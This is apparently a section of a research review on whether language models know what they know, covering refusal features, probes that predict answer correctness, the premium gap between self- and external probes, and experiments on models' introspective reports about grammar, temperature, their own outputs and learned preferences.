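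### Where "I don't know" comes from

Research on small models has identified part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or refuses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from many thousands. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. The researchers called a film, song, city or basketball player "known" if Google's model Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if the model got all of them wrong.

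One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men* activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men* activated the second. The features came from the base model, before any training as an assistant, but they affected refusals in the chat version. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature's direction to the activations, the 2-billion-parameter model refused nearly every question, even about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. As a control, the researchers added randomly chosen features. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

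The features also affect recall. The "unknown" feature, which makes the model refuse, makes it harder for the model to find the answer. Certain attention modules fetch facts from the position of the name, and they drew less from that position when this feature was strong.

Anthropic researchers described how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 article in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the first group. This is why the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declines to answer because the "can't answer" features aren't suppressed. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features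 in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The same mechanism can lead to a made-up answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and this weakened the refusal. Suppressing those features eventually made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

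In the Karpathy case, the network's internal familiarity with him made the model willing to answer, but the question required knowledge of a particular fact about him. By this report's definition, the implied claim "I know this" was not faithful, because it was false and was caused by familiarity with him rather than knowledge of the fact.

Familiarity is only part of the explanation. The Anthropic researchers had to push the features far beyond their usual strength to get visible effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature more closely related to whether an answer will be right. It is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its activation just before a small Gemma model answered predicted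 whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73.

These features have much less effect on the model's reply when someone asks directly what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the familiarity features shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only slightly. A refusal may therefore be a better sign of what the model recognises than its reply when asked directly.

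### Whether models act on what they say they know

A model that correctly reports that it lacks information should also try to get it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) examined this with a text game. Players watch objects go into containers, and some players leave the room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns its team a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask or tell another player something. When the model itself has to answer, it should pass if it stayed in the room to the end. If it left while others remained, the contents may have changed, and it should ask its teammate.

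Always passing would be right half the time, and models that had to act without first writing out any reasoning did little better. A control experiment replaced the action with a question in words. Six models answered, again without writing out reasoning: GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1. They were right 95.0% of the time about whether the teammate knew for certain what was in the container, but 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew. On the question about themselves, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with 77.5%.

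Gemini 3 Flash also shows a gap between words and action, choosing the right action only 50% of the time. The gap was wider in a group of seven weaker models, which were right about their own knowledge 73.8% of the time in words and 39.3% in action. But those models had a similar gap for a teammate's knowledge (86.4% and 44.0%), and they still acted at about chance when the prompt listed what every player knew, so at least part of their difficulty was working out which action fitted the facts. With the same list, six of seven stronger models made the right choice about their own knowledge every time, so they could act on their ignorance once they were told what they didn't know. Letting models reason first had a similar effect, and some recent ones then did as well as people.

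"You" in this game is a character, and a careful reader could work out what that character knows from the prompt alone, so the 61.5% does not measure the models' access to their activations. The models mistakenly treated what the story last mentioned as still true, but they avoided this mistake when the character was someone else.

Other experiments compare a model's probabilities with its decisions. Smolin and Wilder made 16 requests per case, including bets and yes-or-no choices. A model that puts an event at 60% contradicts itself if it refuses a bet at 2:1 odds, which pays off on average whenever the chance is above one in three. In the most capable models, stated probabilities predicted decisions well, and such contradictions were much less common than in weaker models. The weaker models' answers sometimes still seemed to depend on one underlying degree of belief, but the models converted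 it to numbers differently from one request to the next. The cases concerned patients, games and social science experiments rather than the model's own knowledge, so the results show that stated probabilities can guide action, but not that a model knows its own limits.

Refusals provide a more direct test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's confidence, measured in one phase, predicted whether it would decline to answer in the next. Its natural threshold for answering was 38.6% confidence, so it answered many questions that it was more likely to get wrong than right. A model can thus have a usable confidence signal and still answer too readily. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent a question's answerability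 separately from the model's tendency to abstain.

### What a number from a model measures

When a model says it is 80% confident, that number may not describe the state it was in before it was asked. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with moods instead of confidence. They held 100 conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and at every turn asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also trained a probe for each of the four states. To check that the probes measured something relevant, they shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction and had another model judge whether the replies became, for example, happier.

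They read each probe twice, first over the model's last response before the question and then just before the model gave its rating. Across the pairs of model and mood where rating and probe were correlated, the earlier reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings and the later one 13.6%. Part of that difference could come from reading a single position instead of a whole response. But when the conversation continued with the user's next message instead of the question, a reading at the same position was about as weakly related to the rating as the earlier reading was.

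The question itself had changed the state, shifting the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. The ratings had some basis in the model's activations, because pushing the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own mood in only nine of the 32, and ratings changed little when the question was about the user's mood instead of the model's. In larger models, ratings were no more closely linked to the earlier state and matched the mood in question no better.

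A confidence figure is easier to check than a mood rating because researchers can compare it with whether the answer was right. The figure can pass that test even if asking for it changes the model's activations, as long as it contains information about the model's chances of being right. The test doesn't show where that information came from. To find out, researchers could repeat the before-and-after comparison with a probe for correct answers, and check whether the stated confidence tracks the probe's reading from before they asked.

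## Predicting a model's errors from its own activations and from another model's

A confidence score can do well just by tracking how hard questions are for models in general, and so can a probe. Researchers can use a probe on a model's activations, before the model writes anything, to predict fairly well whether its answer will be right. The probe may be detecting something specific to that model, such as whether it has found the fact, or only how hard the question is. To tell these apart, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict a model's errors from other models' activations as well as its own.

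### The question's part and the model's part

Ashuach and colleagues describe the activations h that a model computes for a question as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part is what any model could derive from the question, such as its topic and the people it names. The private part is specific to the model, for example whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. Nobody can measure the two parts separately, but researchers can check whether a probe does better with the model's own activations than with another model's. Ashuach and colleagues call the difference the premium gap:

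premium gap = AUC of the self-probe − AUC of the best external probe

AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Both probes learn to predict whether the target model's answer will be right, and they differ only in which model's activations they use. If the target's activations held only public information about its success, a probe on another model that processed the question equally well would predict that success equally well, and the gap between the two AUCs would be zero.

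The main target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as an outsider for the other two. Another outsider was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into vectors and does not answer questions. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations at the question's last token in every fifth layer, then averaged the AUC over those layers.

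Probing a model's activations on the question alone rules out the possibility that the probe relies on the wording of the answer. Villuri and colleagues found that once a model had written its answer, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations did.

### How agreement between models hides a private signal

On the full test sets, there was almost no premium gap. For facts, the self-probes were slightly better than the embedding model's probe, but only Gemma's self-probe clearly beat the probes trained on other chat models. For mathematics, the embedding model's probe and the other chat models' probes both matched the self-probes. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply contain more information about the question.

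Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations show whether Llama is about to answer correctly, a probe trained on them will usually predict Qwen's success too. Probes on the two models could then predict Qwen's success about equally well, even if each model has private information about itself.

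An invented example with 100 questions shows the effect. Both probes predict whether model A will answer correctly, and the last two columns show how many of their predictions are correct.

| Invented data | Questions | Probe on A's activations | Probe on B's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| Only A right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only B right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
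| All questions | 100 | 78 | 77 |

Over all 100 questions, the two probes are almost equally accurate, but on the 20 questions where the models disagree, the probe on A's activations is right 12 times and the probe on the other model's activations is right 8 times. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model of a pair gets right and the other gets wrong.

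They did not retrain the probes on these subsets. In a training set of only disagreements, A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe on B's activations could learn to predict that A would succeed whenever B was about to fail, so B's private signal would again substitute for A's.

Without retraining, however, the test puts the probe on B's activations at a disadvantage. That probe has learned that A tends to succeed when B does, which is false for every question in the subset. Any private signal in B's activations therefore pushes its predictions the wrong way, which is how it can do worse than guessing in the invented example. A gap is still evidence of private information, because B's activations can have this effect only if they contain information about B in particular. But the size of the gap includes both what A's activations add and the errors that B's activations cause, so it overstates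 how useful the private signal would be on ordinary questions.

### A small gap on facts, none on mathematics

The self-probe beat the best external probe on the disagreement subsets in all nine combinations of target model and factual dataset, and every difference was significant. Nonlinear probes gave the same result. The self-probes had no advantage for mathematics.

The researchers then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a stronger outsider for the other three. These are the premium gaps on disagreements with that model included, with an asterisk for significant differences:

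| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

With the stronger outsider, two of the original nine factual gaps were no longer significant, both on Mintaka.

Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the distance between the best external probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap between the two probes is 0.034, or 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the best external probe and 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own activations. So on questions where the models disagree, even Gemma's own activations predict its success only slightly better than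 chance. These figures are averages over layers. At the best layer, the factual gaps for the three smaller models were between 0.03 and 0.08.

The factual gap is close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and increases towards the last layers. This fits the idea that the private signal comes from retrieving the fact, since early layers mostly process the wording of the question. For MATH, the gap stays near zero at every depth. For GSM1K, outsiders do better at most depths, but each pair of models disagrees on only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions, compared with more than 2,500 for MATH.

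Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can process. Timing may also matter, because the probe uses activations from before the model starts its working, when it has not yet made the mistake that will make its answer wrong. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematical problem, while answers to factual questions were at most 32 tokens long. A private signal might appear later, but testing for it would again require a comparison with another model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that gave a wrong solution by Qwen2.5-3B an error score of 0.932, although the model had rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The model had used 30 instead of 7 as the number of days in a week, a mistake that any reader of the solution could have noticed.

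Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with particular names and topics. In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, then used that sentence's activations to predict success on the original question. This recovered 54% of the probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, but none on GSM1K. Familiarity can be public or private, because some names are widely known and others may be common only in one model's training data.

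### Do models encode their own correctness?

The result is a response to several papers that had found little or no private information about correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole models instead of fitting probes. Each learned from about 10,000 graded answers to predict whether a given model would answer an exam question correctly. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with an AUC of 0.747, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with an AUC of 0.753. Given Llama's answer as well, Qwen scored 0.875 and Llama 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its knowing more of the right answers.

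A difference in strength between two predictors could hide a small self-advantage. One way to remove the effect of that difference is to compare the two models' average AUC when predicting their own errors with their average when predicting each other's. In the three pairs for which Xiao and colleagues report question-only AUCs, the average for self-prediction is higher by 0.005 to 0.013. Differences this small could be chance, but they are also consistent with a private signal as weak as the one in *Masked by Consensus*. Either way, for ordinary questions, a stronger model is often a better judge of whether an answer is right than the model that gave it.

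Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a much weaker model, a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer questions correctly. Given only the question, it reached an AUC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. It succeeded partly because questions with two options are easy to guess and because Llama is better at some topics than others. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the small model scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89. When the test questions came from topics absent from the training data, the small model's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70.

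The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 as its total score fell. Seo and colleagues attribute such a lead to information about the model itself, so their results also suggest that part of the probe's score comes from private information. Their estimate of that part is probably too high, because a small embedding model may miss public features that another chat model would detect. Ashuach and colleagues used stronger outside models and found much smaller gaps, though on different questions.

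A more basic objection is that a private signal may not be about correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that errors based on an association with the subject, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, involve much the same recall as correct answers. Probes on Llama's activations distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for errors without such an association. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but the same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33% of new ones.

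This objection is compatible with the premium gap. Models differ in whether they recall something about a given person, and that recall helps predict whether the answer will be right. The private signal on facts could therefore reflect recall, without any separate representation of truth. Measuring the premium gap on associated errors alone would test this, because recall would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

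*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect little more than that. The model chooses whether to refuse or make something up, so its activations must contain the basis for that choice. But whether an answer is correct depends on how it compares with the world, and the model need not represent that comparison. In the paper's experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

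Comparing answers to the same question also rules out difficulty, because it holds difficulty constant. The candidate ranking used to measure hidden knowledge does this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did, but the activations still contained a signal that distinguished two answers to the same question.

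### A signal in the activations is not a report

*Masked by Consensus* contains no self-reports. The researchers use a probe to predict from activations whether an answer will be right, and they check the predictions by grading the answers. Only the researchers see the probe's output. The premium gap therefore suggests that a model has private information about whether it will answer factual questions correctly, but not that the model can use this information when someone asks how sure it is.

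In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes on the models' activations distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence, however, was mostly at one of two extremes, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. Although the probes could detect the planted errors, they were near chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong.

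In the word-retrieval experiments by Xia and colleagues, probes predicted whether a model would fail to name a word from its definition, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72. The models' own ratings of whether they would recognise the word reached only 0.50 to 0.59. The average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted failure much better than either, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a practical warning signal but do not treat it as evidence of self-knowledge. They did not separately test cases where the models disagreed, so they too could have missed a small private signal.

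Researchers could also use disagreement subsets to test self-reports, by asking a model how likely it is to answer each question correctly and asking a second model to estimate the first one's chances. If the self-report draws on private information, it should predict correctness better than the second model's estimate on questions where the two models disagree. Xiao and colleagues made a similar comparison on all questions, using models that weren't trained for the task. Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of four other small models with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84, while those models' predictions about themselves reached 0.59 to 0.72.

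## Asking models about their own grammar and behaviour

When small models estimated whether their own answers were correct, an outside model did so more accurately. Unlike the correctness of its answers, a model's grammar, settings and habits depend little on the outside world, and researchers can measure them without asking the model about them. They can then check whether the model's statements about itself are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Only researchers read the reports in the experiments that follow, so these experiments test whether models can access their internal states, not how an audience affects what they report.

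### Which of two sentences is grammatical?

A language model gives every sentence a probability, and one that has learned English agreement will give "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared such preferences with the answers models give when asked about the same sentences. For two sentences s₁ and s₂, the direct preference is

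log P(s₁) − log P(s₂).

To measure the stated preference, the researchers asked questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They used eight prompts, and when a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders.

All 21 open models (1.5 to 405 billion parameters) picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance under both methods. But the two methods often disagreed about particular sentence pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

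Even a strong correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities would not have shown self-knowledge. Both reflect English grammar, so the answers should also correlate with the probabilities of any other competent model, and more strongly if the two models are similar. Since a model is most similar to itself, its answers could match its own probabilities best without the model having any access to them. Song and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts. Their best comparison models were versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started.

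They found no such advantage. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model or another model in its family. The correlation was lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. After an adjustment for how similar the models' probabilities were, the correlation was 0.05 higher with unrelated models and members of the same family than with the model itself.

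In a second experiment, the models were asked which of two words better continued a text, and the result was the same. Half the texts were nonsense sentences or random words, for which no continuation is correct. Models have less reason to agree with each other on such texts, so any access to their own preferences should have been easier to detect.

The comparison with near-twins could miss a weak form of access. Their probabilities are so alike that a model with access to its own would barely outperform its twin. Testing only sentences on which the twins disagree would help, as it did in the experiments on predicting errors. The low correlation within each model is harder to reconcile with access, because the answers of a model that could use its own probabilities should correlate with them at well above 0.25. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better, but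 most companies don't release the probabilities needed to check.

### Reading the temperature from the text

The user or developer sets a model's sampling temperature for each request, so the model can't have learned the current setting from its training data. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high".

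Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a deliberately weak sense, because the report is accurate and the temperature affected the style of the sentence, which in turn led to the report. Gemini's answer when they asked how it had written a poem does not qualify. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, and they attribute this claim to imitation of human writers.

Song and colleagues replied in their paper on privileged self-access with the experiment in which models asked to write a "crazy" sentence reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting. Three of the four models also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant.

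Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to clarify a concept and did not measure accuracy. The reply could not use their original model, which was no longer available. They had chosen it because its style varied more with temperature than its successor's did, so newer models may have had less evidence to work from. But a clearer effect of temperature on style would help an outside reader just as much. Comșa and Shanahan also suggested that a model could draft several answers in a hidden reasoning trace and estimate its uncertainty from how much they differ, but an outsider could also sample several answers and compare them.

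### Predicting one's own answers

Models predict their own short answers better than outsiders do, at least after training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their output would be if they had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers checked the predictions by running the original prompt separately. They asked for a property of the output rather than the output itself because a model could otherwise just continue the prompt, and they did not let it write out reasoning first.

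Without training on their own behaviour, models were about as accurate as always giving the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not seen in training. The researchers then trained a second model, the outsider, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Outsider |
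|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama gives in to hints or to "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The advantage on short answers held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

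A model might still have memorised a description of itself during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, so its predictions had at least partly followed the change.

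The models had also learned something about their less likely answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated model would predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". In a test with lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers. Training another model on the same behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

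Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out that the continuation would be "Fuji" and later ones picking out the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a model cannot compute a whole review before it writes its first token. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. The training also brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

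Song and colleagues object that the outsiders were too different from the models they predicted. A model nearly identical to Llama, trained on Llama's behaviour, might predict that behaviour as well as Llama does. This seems likely, since the other model could simulate its own answer, which would usually match Llama's. The advantage would then belong to a group of similar models rather than to one model alone, though this would not count against self-simulation.

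Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is privileged access but not that it is introspection in their stronger sense, because the model need not represent its own state as such. The model's advantage over an outsider also depends on whether the outsider can run the model. An outsider who can run it doesn't need to predict a one-word answer, because producing the answer takes about as much computation as predicting it.

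### Reporting the reasons for a choice

A model that can predict its choice may be unable to report what the choice depends on. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that could not be guessed from common sense. Each of 100 characters had one type of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

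The researchers then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weight each attribute had in those choices. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

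Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The models' reports are much better than the guesses of an outsider who sees only the question, and the models could not work out the weights by rereading their choices. But an outsider who collects enough of those choices can recover the weights, which is how the researchers measured them.

The extra training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. That result is harder to interpret because common sense could again help the models answer correctly. Another model might guess fairly well what GPT-4o thinks Jean Valjean looks for in a breakfast cereal, for example, so the right comparison would be between GPT-4o's reports and another model's guesses.

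Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models' reports draw on the weights behind their choices. Learning the choices might also have given the models a separate description of the preferences, which they then repeat. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examined the internals of open Qwen3 models to distinguish these possibilities. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned the choices well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. The weights reported by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with those they used.

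In a more lightly trained 32-billion-parameter model, accurate choices came well before accurate reports:

| Training step | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with weights used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model on reports. When they removed the effects of training layer by layer, the later version was affected five or six layers earlier, which suggests that the preferences had moved. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers produced much better reports than training all of them. Atkinson and colleagues think a preference must be stored early enough for the layers that put it into words to use it.

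The researchers also measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that did not (identical patterns would score 1). This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the same stored preference causes both the choice and the report, which accuracy alone cannot establish. The researchers built all the accurate models on the later version of the network and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other effect of longer training might account for part of the difference.

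### Explaining one's own activations

Researchers can also train a model to describe its internal states. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, inserted them into the input of a second copy or another model, and trained that model to describe what kind of text activates each vector. For a vector active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Both scores below have a maximum of 100. The first measures how closely descriptions of new features match reference descriptions, and the second measures how well descriptions of whole activation vectors predict where those vectors are active.

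| Model that gives the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B does as well as the model itself. As with grammar, similarity seems to be what matters. Singh and colleagues point out that a model already works with vectors in its own format, while a different model has to learn a translation. Results from the 70-billion-parameter Llama support this explanation. It scored only 63.9 on features when it had to learn the translation from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers prepared one in advance.

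The format of the vectors can't explain another result, because the task involved only text. Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task and 8.9% for Qwen before training. Qwen also did better than Llama (64.0% against 54.1%) at predicting the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from another prompt. As in the experiments on self-prediction, Qwen may simulate its own answer. Testing a near-twin of Qwen could show whether the advantage is specific to this model.

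### Predicting labels computed from activations

Some researchers have argued that models can report their activations after seeing examples in the prompt, without extra training. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used sentences about moral and immoral acts. They ran a model on each sentence, measured its activations along a chosen direction and converted the measurement into a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the label of a new one.

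One direction separated moral from immoral acts, and the others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best on the moral direction and generally did better on components that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a limited part of their internal activity.

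The labels come from the activations, which in turn come from the sentence, so anyone who notices that one label goes with cruel acts can predict it without access to the model. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the classifier that defines the direction. The new direction still gave every sentence a label computed from the activations, but the label was now unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

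For the principal components, linear classifiers with access only to the unprocessed input predicted the labels at least as well as the model did from the same number of examples. The results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The shuffled-label experiment is the weaker of the two as evidence that models lack access. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that some directions are harder to report than others, and an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a few hundred examples. The input-only classifiers are a more direct answer to the original claim. Singh and colleagues do not claim that every experiment of this type must fail.

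They applied the same control to Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, which asks whether models can report a conflict between what they know and what a prompt claims. One prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, although the correct answer is Paris. To measure how strongly each answer is present, the researchers insert activations from the model's response, one at a time, into a separate prompt and let the model continue. The dominance of an answer b is

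(number of activations whose continuation mentions b) / (number of activations examined).

They sorted the scores into three classes and asked the model to predict the class after 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the unprocessed vectors for two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London".

| | Correct answer's class | False answer's class |
|---|---|---|
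| Llama 3 70B, own prediction | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, own prediction | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

The classifier's results show that the names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, perhaps because some names are much more common than others. Its higher accuracy does not prove that it is better at the task, because it had about 450 training examples, many more than the models had.

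Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation for the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and the model's reports shifted accordingly, so the reports depend on the activations. But Singh and colleagues argue that the injection may change how the model represents the name "London", and that the model may then work out the label from that representation. To rule this out, an experiment would have to change an answer's dominance without changing how the model represents the names.

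### Changing an internal state without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations towards one of the labels. In one version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence, so it could succeed by describing a kind act. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by having models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100 from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment, and was asked to raise it. Nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured. For comparison, the researchers reversed the score in some sessions and replaced it with random numbers in others.

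Four Llama and Qwen models were tested on sentiment, morality and truth. In the middle layers, activations drifted towards positive sentiment under all three kinds of feedback, including random numbers, so most of the drift had nothing to do with the score. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and datasets.

This is a strict test of privileged access, but it is also difficult for reasons that have little to do with access. A model that repeats the same sentence has few ways to vary its activations and learn what raises the score. A model might also be able to report a state it cannot change. The result therefore counts more against the earlier claim that models control their activations than against their ability to report them.

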